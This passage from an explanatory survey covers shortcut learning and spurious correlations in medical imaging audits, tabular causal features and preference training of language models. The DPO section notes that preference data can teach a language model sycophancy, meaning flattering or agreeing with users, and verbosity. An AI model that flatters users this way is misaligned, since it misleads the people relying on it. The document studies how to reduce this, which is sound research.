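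It is not clear what the selected examples have in common. In the chest X-rays, a category called "Pleural Other" applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, a real but modest difference. For the photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues had language and vision models propose descriptions, such as "extreme weather conditions", but found the results unreliable. They also softened their claim before publication. The preprint's abstract says that the positive correlation is often an artefact of combining different kinds of examples, while the published abstract says that it can be.

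OODSelect is good evidence that an upward line can coexist with large subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse, but it doesn't show that a shortcut is the reason. Those models also differ from the others in architecture, pretraining and much else, and any of these differences might explain their errors. But when Miller and colleagues varied only the amount of training data, they could attribute the change in both accuracies to the amount of data. Attributing an error to a particular feature requires changing that feature and seeing whether the model's answer changes, as in the experiments with planted shortcuts.

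### Whether causal features transfer better

In tabular data, each feature is a named column, so researchers can choose which ones a model uses. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used this to test a popular idea. If a label depends on its direct causes the same way everywhere and the data contain all of those causes, then a model that uses only them has the lowest worst-case error under arbitrarily large interventions on the features.

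They took 16 tasks, such as predicting income, voting and hospital readmission, and sorted the columns using published research and expert advice. They counted a column as causal if it almost certainly influenced the label and the reverse was hard to argue. A wider set, "arguably causal", added columns whose influence was plausible or might run both ways. In the diabetes task, education and former smoking are causal, obesity and diet are arguably causal, and high blood pressure is anti-causal, meaning that diabetes contributes to it. Models in that task are trained on some racial groups and tested on others.

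Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, models with access to every column had the highest accuracy in both the original and new domains, up to statistical error. They also often lost less accuracy in the new domain than the causal models did, and significantly less in seven tasks. The causal models lost less only when predicting hospital deaths, because they predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Adding anti-causal columns to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had such columns. IRM and similar methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal columns.

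The narrow causal sets made this a hard test for causal models. Nastl and Hardt classed five of the hospital-death task's 7,491 columns as causal, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models often did little more than predict the majority label. The arguably causal sets are a fairer comparison. Models trained on them were also less accurate than models trained on the full sets, but in 15 tasks the two had statistically indistinguishable drops in accuracy under distribution shift.

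Mistakes in sorting the columns are unlikely to explain the overall result. Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random subsets of columns for each task, and only a few subsets, all in one task, clearly beat the full set. That task was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly. The subsets that did better all left out the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

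They suggest a simple explanation for why using every column works. If two domains differ only in how often each combination of features occurs, the best predictor in one is also the best in the other. More columns then help approximate that predictor, whether or not they are causal.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the "causal" columns were often the ones whose relation to the label changed. They looked at the three tasks where causal models lagged furthest behind. In the income task, the relation to the label changed a great deal for place of birth and race, which Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, while it changed little or not at all for many non-causal columns. Either the classification was wrong or unmeasured variables were distorting the relations, so in their view the study shows that the assumptions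 of the causal theory failed, not that the theory is false. Nastl and Hardt make much the same point, since they say they are questioning how realistic those assumptions are.

Machlanski and colleagues also built an artificial example in which the causal model wins. In a simplified version, the label is

y = x + s × r + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is the other feature, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. In training s is 1, so a model with both features learns to add them. Its mean squared error in the new domain is 1 + (1 − s)², against 1 + s² for a model that uses only x. If s stays at 1, the errors are 1 and 2, and if it changes to −1 they are 5 and 2. The model that uses only x has the lower error once s falls below one half. The example shows that a model should avoid a feature whose effect reverses, but it says little about causation. The equation computes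 y from r as well as from x, so r is also a cause of the label by the usual test of intervention.

### Hidden confounding

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that influences both the features and the label. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) argues that shifts in hidden confounders explain why ERM does well in these comparisons and why non-causal features help it.

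Suppose a pupil's test score is 2 points for each hour of tutoring plus a number for how well prepared the pupil was before the tutoring. Nobody records preparation, and schools with less prepared pupils give them more tutoring.

| School | Average hours | Average preparation (hidden) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| B | 4 | 52 | 60 |
| C | 6 | 38 | 50 |

Within each school, an extra hour of tutoring raises the score by 2 points. Across the three schools, the average score is 5 points lower for each extra hour. If pupils in the same school get similar amounts of tutoring, a model given only the hours will learn a slope close to the one across schools. At a fourth school, where pupils are well prepared (66) and get 6 hours of tutoring, the average score is 78, but the line through the first three schools' averages predicts 50.

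Tutoring causes higher scores, so a model restricted to causal features would still use it and still get the fourth school wrong. Last year's score might have no effect on this year's, but it contains information about preparation. If it measures preparation well, a model that uses it alongside tutoring hours can recover the effect of 2 points per hour and predict about 78.

Reddy and colleagues simulated a case of this kind, known as Simpson's paradox. Linear regression on the observed feature got the direction of that feature's effect wrong, and so did IRM and Group DRO. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the feature's average, recovered the right direction. A further feature with information about the hidden variable improved the predictions more.

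They also prove that, under this kind of shift, maximising the information in the predictions requires learning relations specific to each environment. In the case Marty and colleagues analysed, by contrast, a model that infers where an example came from does worse in a new place. The two results are compatible because, in the tutoring example, information about a school stands in for preparation, which affects scores the same way everywhere. A hospital's marker on an X-ray has no such stable relation to disease.

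Hidden confounding is a plausible explanation for many of Nastl and Hardt's results, since surveys and hospital records rarely include every cause of an outcome. There is reason to prefer causal features only if the recorded ones are complete enough that their relation to the label stays the same when conditions change.

### How large a shift has to be

Even with every cause recorded, restricting a model to causal features pays off only if the other features change enough. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work this out for a small linear example modelled on skin cancer. The label has two causes and two effects, which can be thought of as symptoms:

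label = cause 1 + cause 2 + noise

symptom = label + noise (for each symptom)

All the noise terms are independent with variance 1. In the new population, both causes and the first symptom rise by t for reasons unrelated to the label's noise, and the rest of the process that generates the data stays the same.

The sum of the causes and each symptom are separate estimates of the label, each with error variance 1. Averaging independent estimates reduces the error, so the mean squared error in training is 1 with the causes alone, 1/2 with the causes and one symptom, and 1/3 with the causes and both symptoms. After the shift, the first symptom is too high by t. The full model gives it a weight of one third, so its mean squared error rises by (t/3)² = t²/9. The shift in the causes adds no error, because the label rises with them.

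| Shift, t | All features | Causes and the stable symptom | Causes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The model with all features is best until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats the model with only the causes until about 2.4. The model with only the causes is never the best here, because adding the stable symptom always helps.

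A developer usually won't know t or which symptom is stable. In one version of the example, the training data come from two populations that differ only in the first cause. Nothing in those data shows that a symptom will shift, and Kostin and colleagues note that IRM and Group DRO then give the same model as ordinary training.

A few labelled examples from the new population can be enough to choose between models. Kostin and colleagues train a candidate model for each plausible set of features and use the new labels to discard the poor models. When one of two candidates is nearly perfect, the number of labels required is of the order of 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new population, plus a minimum that depends on the number of features. They also prove that no method can reliably succeed with a smaller order of labels. In the example, 1/Δ for the two leading models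 is 18 when t is 1, about 4 when t is 2 and about 1 when t is 3. Large shifts are therefore easy to adapt to, and they are also the ones where knowing the causal structure helps most. When the shift is small, identifying the better model takes more labels, but using the wrong one adds little error.

The method needs at least one candidate that does well in the new population, and the theory covers only linear regression. On real gene-expression data, Kostin and colleagues found no set of features that passed the usual invariance tests, probably because of hidden confounding. They therefore used all 512 subsets of features as candidates.

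### Whether scale removes the problem

Many researchers would expect much larger models and datasets to make these choices less important. Miller and colleagues' results give limited support to this. More data from the same distribution improved accuracy under shift, but models stayed on the same line relating it to accuracy on the original distribution. Pretraining on ImageNet changed that relation for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles may help a model cope with a new camera trap, while satellites always photograph the ground from directly above. If that is right, the effect of extra data depends mainly on whether they vary the feature that later shifts.

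*Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* (Kirk and Krueger, 2022) argues that training ever larger models on fixed datasets may leave them relying on unreliable correlations. The danger is greatest when people use a predictive model to choose actions. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients. A model trained on the records could correctly predict that patients who receive the drug are more likely to die. If a hospital used those predictions to choose treatments, it might withhold a drug that saves lives. More records of the same kind would make the model more confident in the same prediction.

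One objection is that web-scale data are varied. They include reports of clinical trials, explanations of why doctors prescribe the drug, and records from many places with different habits. Learning what the drug does helps a model predict all of this. Developers can also train a model further on the results of its own actions, which breaks the correlation directly. These objections are strong where such data exist, but weaker for a new hospital system or a rare disease, where the model may have little except the local records. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the relevant variation the data contain, which can't be judged from the number of examples alone.

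One way to look for unreliable patterns in a large model is to ask it close variants of the same question. A model that answers one version correctly and fails on another may be relying on an incidental detail. But random variation between attempts can produce the same failure, so inconsistency alone doesn't measure reliance on shortcuts. Questions drawn from those that some model has already failed are also a poor guide to how often such errors occur in normal use.

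For models trained on much of the web, it is often unclear which test data are out-of-distribution. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that match images to text on their selected subsets, without further training. The correlations were no longer negative, and ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. Both sets of images may have been equally out-of-distribution, because the models had no training on the specific tasks. Or both may have been in the training data, since many of the datasets are public.

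*LAION-C* (2025) introduces a benchmark that addresses part of this problem. An older benchmark tested ImageNet models on distortions such as blur and heavy JPEG compression, which are common on the web and so no longer new to current models. LAION-C uses six artificial distortions designed to be rare even on the web. Many models found them difficult, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. This is evidence that those models can generalise to unfamiliar images. It is weaker evidence about spurious correlations, because distortion makes every feature harder to see, whereas a shortcut fails when a feature is still visible but no longer goes with the label.

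## Audits of medical and scientific systems

Comparisons across many models rarely identify the feature behind an error, but an audit of a single system sometimes can, especially if the auditors already suspect a particular feature. Many of the best-known audits concern medical images, which contain traces of each hospital's equipment and practices.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a standard image network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, then tested it on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data and from other hospitals. The 158,323 X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels, which came from radiologists' written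 reports, marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as showing pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the network scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | Test at NIH | Test at Mount Sinai | Test on both, pooled | Test in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
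| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did significantly worse at the other hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled test images, but on each hospital's images alone it did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's images. The high pooled score came from comparisons between hospitals. In nearly three quarters of the pairs used to compute it, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the image without it came from NIH. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scored 0.861.

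In Indiana the same network scored 0.815, slightly higher than its score within either training hospital. This was lower than in the pooled test mostly because recognising the hospital no longer helped it. The difference would still matter to a doctor who trusted the pooled result. With a cut-off that caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% in Indiana.

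Zech and colleagues trained a network solely to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right about 95.6% of the Indiana test images and more than 99.9% of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. Heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output, highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, the network identified NIH with at least 95% certainty from an average of 36 individual regions per image. That count may be too high, because the network's output for each region also depends on pixels outside it.

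Similar clues exist within a single hospital. Another network sorted Mount Sinai's portable X-rays by whether they came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, and made no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had an inverted colour scheme, so air appeared white. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

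A network that can recognise the hospital doesn't necessarily use it for diagnosis. To test whether it did, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both, pooled | AUC in Indiana |
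|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The hospitals were presumably just as easy to tell apart in all five sets, but networks did better on the pooled test when the hospital predicted the disease. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the researchers changed the correlation themselves. The decline in Indiana is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap, again because there were so few cases.

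### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

When one source supplies all the images of a disease and another supplies all the healthy ones, a model can get every label right by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, argue that developers had gathered COVID-19 X-rays in a way that created a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. They found that recent detection systems relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease, and that seemingly accurate systems failed at new hospitals. Developers had also collected CT scans and images of other diseases this way.

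*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives the patient's position and text annotations on the image as examples of shortcut features. It names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models that a review found one year into the pandemic, and notes that adding more data does not necessarily help.

Staff usually X-ray the sickest patients in bed, with the beam passing from front to back, so the beam's direction can indicate how ill a patient is. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained to be invariant to this direction. On images from other hospitals, it did better than an ordinary classifier and earlier methods for handling confounders. This is more specific evidence of a spurious correlation than a drop in accuracy would be, because the training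 targeted one suspected feature, although the constraint may also have helped in other ways.

A more drastic fix is to remove everything outside the lungs from the image before classifying it. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used a network that first located the lungs and then classified the image. Its heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists also consider important for COVID-19. Bassi and Attux still found bias from the image databases, so heatmaps that highlighted relevant areas did not guarantee that the model was unbiased.

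Auditors can also look for shortcuts in the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks, called detectives, that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a detective can separate COVID-19 images from the rest better than chance, that property is a shortcut in the dataset. COVIDx, an open dataset from computer scientists, had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast. Three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither, but they could still contain shortcuts that these detectives would miss, such as text annotations.

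### Screening a dataset for risky attributes

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT, a tool that screens a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) explains that the tool rates each recorded attribute on its utility and detectability. Utility is how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

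Zech and colleagues' data illustrate why both detectability and utility matter. Across the full NIH and Mount Sinai collections, knowing the hospital removes about 32% of the uncertainty about pneumonia (measured as entropy), and a network can detect the hospital almost perfectly. In the version with equal pneumonia rates, the hospital is presumably just as detectable, but its utility is zero. The performance gap between the pooled test and Indiana disappeared in that version.

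*Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced the approach for images, compared its ratings with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models. The screening reliably identified artefacts that biased the models, including nearly imperceptible ones.

The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) describes what the G-AUDIT tool found in two medical datasets. In the image dataset, the riskiest attributes were image height, image width and year of collection. In health records used to study physicians' stigmatising language, clinical specialty ranked above patient sex and race for several tasks. A check for bias only by sex or race would have missed these attributes.

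Image size could be a clue to disease if it reveals which clinic took the picture. The newspaper gives the example of a dataset that combines images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The two use different cameras, and the cancer clinic often puts a ruler in the picture to track a tumour's growth, so a model can learn to associate camera quality and rulers with cancer. In another case, a model produced 40% more false positives when clinicians had marked the skin.

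G-AUDIT's rankings are hypotheses about risk, and a model trained on the data may not use the top-ranked attributes. The tool can only rank attributes that somebody has recorded. It also can't determine whether an attribute such as a patient's age is spurious or one that doctors want the model to use.

### Two networks that read X-ray diffraction

X-rays passing through a crystal form a pattern of bright reflections, called Bragg reflections, whose positions depend on how the atoms are arranged. Interpreting these patterns takes expertise. In *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns of Ti–6Al–4V*, Yue, Tripathi and colleagues therefore used deep learning to analyse patterns from a titanium alloy whose crystals occur in two forms, alpha and beta.

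In October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published a comparison of two networks that estimated the proportions of these forms in the same alloy. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, both networks were pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and one also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then fine-tuned each on only 250 experimental patterns, and both were highly accurate in ordinary tests.

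Robustness tests and attention heatmaps showed that the network without simulated training relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on the Bragg reflections. Accuracy alone could not have distinguished them. The result suggests training on simulations first as a remedy, presumably because this trained the network on the reflections before exposing it to the quirks of real images. However, this is a single comparison, and Radar Digital gives no accuracy figures, so it is hard to judge how similar the two networks were.

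Heavy use of the background isn't always a mistake. In *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a network that had to distinguish two nickel compounds sometimes avoided the bright spots and focused on regions that looked empty. The two compounds produce spots very close together, and the proposed explanation is that the network avoids one compound's spots to check for the other's. When the researchers shifted the whole pattern, the area the network relied on moved with it, which is evidence that the network was following the pattern and not a fixed position in the image.

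It is a mistake to trust a model just because its heatmap highlights the diffraction peaks. *SPEAR* (2026) points out that many peaks can shift together when a material's composition changes. A standard heatmap then can't easily separate the peak that drives a property from one that merely changes alongside it. *Knowledge-Driven XRD Phase Identification via Multi-View Retrieval and Explanation* (2026) takes such heatmaps as a sign that its model learned physically meaningful rules and not artefacts of the dataset.

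### What each test can establish

The table compares the main audit methods. A nuisance variable is one that should not affect the answer, such as the hospital.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at an outside site | How well the system performs there | Why performance changed |
| Heatmaps | Roughly where the influential parts of the input are | Which property of those parts matters, and whether it is a legitimate clue |
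| Editing the suspected feature | Whether this model's output depends on the edit | Whether the edit changed anything else, and whether other shortcuts exist |
| Predicting the nuisance variable from the input | Whether the input reveals it | Whether the diagnostic model uses it |
| Changing the correlation in the training data | Whether training on such data produces the shortcut | How much a particular finished model relies on it |

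Accuracy can fall at a new site even if the model has not learned a shortcut, because patients, equipment and labelling usually differ between sites. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana ones came from outpatients. The labelling program for Mount Sinai also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, a looser standard than the other sites used.

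It is fairer to compare a network's score at a new site with that of a network trained there than with its own score at the original site. The Mount Sinai network's score fell by 0.085 at NIH, from 0.802 to 0.717, but the network trained at NIH scored only 0.750 there. About 60% of the fall may therefore be due to the NIH test being harder. The NIH network's score fell by only 0.055 at Mount Sinai, but it was 0.107 below the score of the network trained there. Differences in labelling could still explain some of these gaps.

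Good performance at a new site doesn't rule out a shortcut, as DeGrave and colleagues warn. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube might do well at any hospital where the test images include treated patients. But in an emergency department it could miss the patients who still need a diagnosis, because they have not yet received a tube.

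Editing the input, as in the experiments with planted shortcuts, gives the most direct evidence about a trained model. But the effects of a hospital's image processing are much harder to remove than a pen mark on a skin lesion. A generative network can alter a whole image, though it may change several features at once.

These audits show that models sometimes rely on shortcuts, but not how often. Researchers tend to investigate systems they already suspect, and journals and newspapers favour striking failures. Many of the systems were also research models, including the pneumonia network, which was Zech and colleagues' own reproduction of a published model called CheXNet. Estimating how often medical products rely on shortcuts would require auditing a representative sample of products in clinical use.

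## Language models trained on preferences and grades

The medical networks learned from one correct label per image. Many requests to a language model, such as requests for advice, have no single correct answer, but people can usually say which of two responses is better. Developers therefore train language models on these comparisons and, where a program can check the result, on grades. Both kinds of feedback can correlate with features the developer doesn't want the model to use.

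### Learning from comparisons

For each prompt, an annotator (a person or another model) picks the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the language model as a reference and measures how far training has moved the probabilities of the two responses:

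m = β × [ln(winner's probability now ÷ its reference probability) − ln(loser's probability now ÷ its reference probability)]

The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The loss for the pair is

log(1 + e^(−m))

At the start of training, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, m rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22.

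This is the same logistic regression as in the film review example. Suppose m is a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' features. Each step then changes every weight in proportion to (1 − p) × the difference in that weight's feature, where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). If the winning response is longer, the weight on length rises, whatever the annotator's reason for choosing that response. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them) among the spurious features that correlate with human preferences in training data.

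### Why correct labels and more data may not be enough

One might expect a model to stop relying on length once it has seen enough correctly labelled pairs. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove that this generally fails under the following assumptions:

- The model scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights.
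- Changing a spurious feature while holding the core features fixed never changes which response people prefer.
- No feature difference is an exact weighted sum of the others.
- The margins m stay well below 1 in size, so that a straight line approximates the logistic curve.

With unlimited data, training then settles on weights w that satisfy

Σw = 2μ

Here w is β times the change in the weights, μ is the average difference between winner and loser on each feature, and Σ contains the average products of those differences. The equation is the same as for a least-squares fit with a target margin of 2 for every pair.

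An invented example shows how a model learns to give weight to length. In every pair of responses, the better one wins. Its quality is higher by 1 point in half of the pairs ("close") and by 3 points in the other half ("clear"). The winner is either one unit longer or one unit shorter than the loser.

| How often the winner is longer | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Half of close pairs and half of clear pairs | 0.80 | 0 |
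| 75% of close pairs and 75% of clear pairs | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| No close pairs and all clear pairs | 1.00 | −1.00 |

In the second row, winners are longer on average. Quality alone gives the close pairs too small a margin, so the model also uses length to make up part of the shortfall. In the third row, winners and losers have the same average length, but length correlates with the difference in quality. A negative weight on length evens out the margins, so the model learns to favour short responses even though annotators chose long ones just as often. These two rows illustrate the theorem's two channels, a mean difference between winners and losers and a correlation with core features.

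The example fits the last assumption only loosely, since some of its margins exceed 2. Under the exact loss, further training would slowly shrink length's share of the weight in the second row, as in the four-input task. In the third row, length would keep as much weight as quality, because the data contain no close pair in which the winner is longer.

The theorem also allows for exceptions in which the two channels cancel exactly. One is a standard model of annotators, in which the probability of choosing a response is a logistic function of the difference in core features. Logistic regression with unlimited data then recovers a spurious weight of zero. So the result depends on the spurious feature helping to predict the winner better than a weighted sum of core features does alone. That seems likely in practice, since real annotators have no reason to follow the logistic curve exactly,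 but it is an empirical question.

If the average length difference changes after training, the average margin changes by the size of that change times the weight on length. More data from the old distribution makes the estimate of this weight more precise but doesn't reduce the weight.

### How the pairs come to differ in style

Developers can create a mean difference by the way they collect responses. A cheap method takes every winner from a large model and every loser from a smaller one, with no annotator. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that a style feature alone can then identify the winner with accuracy

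½ + ½ × |rate in the large model − rate in the small model|

If the large model uses bullet points in 70% of responses and the small one in 30%, a model trained on the pairs can use bullet points to identify the winner 70% of the time, however many pairs the developer collects. If the large model uses more bullet points than the small one in mathematics and fewer in coding, the differences may cancel across the dataset, but a model that can tell mathematics from coding can still use bullet points as a shortcut.

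Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B, a small open model, on datasets with the same prompts but different responses. The original dataset, with responses from many models ranked by a judge model, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 percentage points. Datasets with responses from only two models each lowered it by 0.1 points on average. These datasets differed from the original in judging as well as in the number of models. In a further experiment without a judge, using responses from more models recovered part of the loss for most of the models trained, which is better evidence that variety itself helps.

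*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares DPO, KTO (a related preference method) and ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, using tasks in mathematics, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions about a document. The spurious correlation affected either 10% or 90% of the data. The stronger correlation often made the models worse, but not always, and the harm varied with the task.

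### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. Each response in a tie counts as the winner half of the time, either through random labels or because the pair appears once in each order. The loss function stays the same. For a tie that appears in both orders, the two losses add up to

log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m)

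This sum is smallest at m = 0, where the model scores the two responses equally. Suppose the model prefers the longer response with a margin of 2, so p is 0.88. The loss pushes the margin up with a force of 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 when the label favours the longer response, and down with a force of 0.88 when it favours the shorter one, so the net push is 0.76 downwards. This net push shrinks as the margin shrinks and is zero when the margin is zero. The two responses have the same core features, so the push does not change the core weights directly.

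A developer could instead collect pairs in which the better response is shorter. That works faster, but the developer has to know that length is the problem, and too many such pairs would teach the model to avoid long responses. Ties can work even if nobody has identified the spurious feature, as long as the tied responses differ in it. The dataset still needs ordinary pairs, since ties alone give no information about which core features make a response better.

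In a simple case, Moya and colleagues bound how much of the spurious weight remains. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs, and let r be how much more the spurious features vary within ties than within ordinary pairs, measured as a ratio of mean squares. The remaining fraction is at most

α / (α + (1 − α) × r)

If a quarter of the pairs are ties and r is 5, at most 37.5% of the weight remains.

The researchers also tested a neural network that received core and spurious features only after a random nonlinear mixing. When they reversed the spurious correlations, the network picked the better option about 25% of the time, half as often as random guessing would. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a summary from the same project, reports that accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Making a quarter of the data ties had little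 effect in small datasets, but raised accuracy to around 70% once there were 32,000 pairs. The lack of improvement without ties is good evidence that the problem persists when the theorem's assumptions don't hold, at least in data built to contain it.

The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, to choose between two hotels. The model was given each hotel's price, distance, rating and amenities, along with irrelevant details such as lobby size, street number and number of employees. In training, the irrelevant details correlated at 0.99 with the hotel's true value. The informative ties in the table differed strongly in these details, and the other ties differed less.

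| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With less informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Informative ties did ten points better under reversal than the other kind, although both added the same amount of data. The extra data could still explain some of the gain from adding ties. If the three tests are equally hard, a model that ignored the irrelevant details entirely should score about the same on all of them, so the 83% in the middle column leaves some doubt that the repair was complete. The task is also artificial, with a small model and features that the researchers chose. Fine-tuning a large language model may have effects that a theory of fixed features doesn't describe, such as changing which persona the model adopts.

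### Choosing ties, and reversing labels instead

A tie has no effect on training if the model already scores both options equally. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses this to save computation. The method first trains a model on ordinary pairs, then estimates how much each candidate tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. The exact calculation needs the spurious features and the curvature of the loss, which are often unavailable or take a lot of computation to estimate.

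A cheaper version ranks ties by the size of the model's margin, which requires only running the model on both responses. If the differences within ties follow a normal distribution of a suitable shape, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

m × tanh(m/2)

By this formula, a tie with a margin of 2 is worth about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. In linear models, neural networks and language models, the selected ties reduced reliance on spurious correlations about as much as a larger number of ties picked at random. The guarantee holds only when the total weight of the ties is small, because training on one tie reduces the benefit of similar ones.

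Ranking by margin is also risky if some pairs in the pool are not true ties. A large margin may mean that the model relies on length, or that one response really is better, in which case the method would select exactly the pairs that should not count as ties. The researchers partly avoid this by creating each tie themselves, changing a response's style in a known way that roughly preserves its quality, but then they must know which style feature to change.

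In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) search the existing data for preference pairs whose answers differ only in style. They wanted a language model to recall facts from documents it had recently trained on. Each pair marked a reference answer as better than the model's own answer to the same question. The model's answer was factually correct in about two thirds of the pairs, so ordinary DPO lowered the probability of correct answers because of their wording.

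A judge model sorts the pairs into those with a factual difference and those that differ only in style. The training method keeps the labels of the factual pairs. In the style-only pairs, it swaps winner and loser and gives each pair a weight of p / (1 − p), where p is now the share of pairs with a factual difference. With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, the weight is 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3. If reference answers are shorter than the model's answers by the same amount in every pair, the net push towards short answers is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0.

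Balanced ties do not counter the push from the ordinary pairs at the first step, because every margin is then zero and a tie's two orders cancel each other. They resist the spurious preference only after it has begun to form. Reversed pairs cancel the push starting at the first step, though the proof covers only that step and assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair. Reversed pairs also depend more on the judge. If the judge passes an incorrect answer, the reversed label trains the model towards the error every time, whereas a balanced label does so half of the time.

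Yamamoto and Kawahara report that their method improved accuracy in their setting and ordinary DPO didn't. Their method reached 98.2% overall accuracy on AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time. The two methods suit somewhat different problems, since deciding whether two answers agree on a fact is much easier than deciding whether two pieces of advice are equally good.

That second kind of decision is the main obstacle to training on ties. Moya and colleagues describe constructing ties at scale as an open problem. Annotators could mark pairs as equally good, or a model could rewrite a response in many ways without changing its quality, with a check afterwards. But annotators see only how good a response looks. A reader of the project summary raised this objection, using the example of a quick judgement that has a correlation of 0.8 with real quality and a careful one that has 0.95.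 Pairs that tie on careful inspection can still differ at a glance, so training on them reduces reliance on superficial appeal. The reply accepted that tie training can't take a model beyond the careful judgement. If flattery fools even careful annotators, the "ties" will include flattering responses that are worse than their partners, and no choice of labels will reveal this.

### When a grader supplies the feedback

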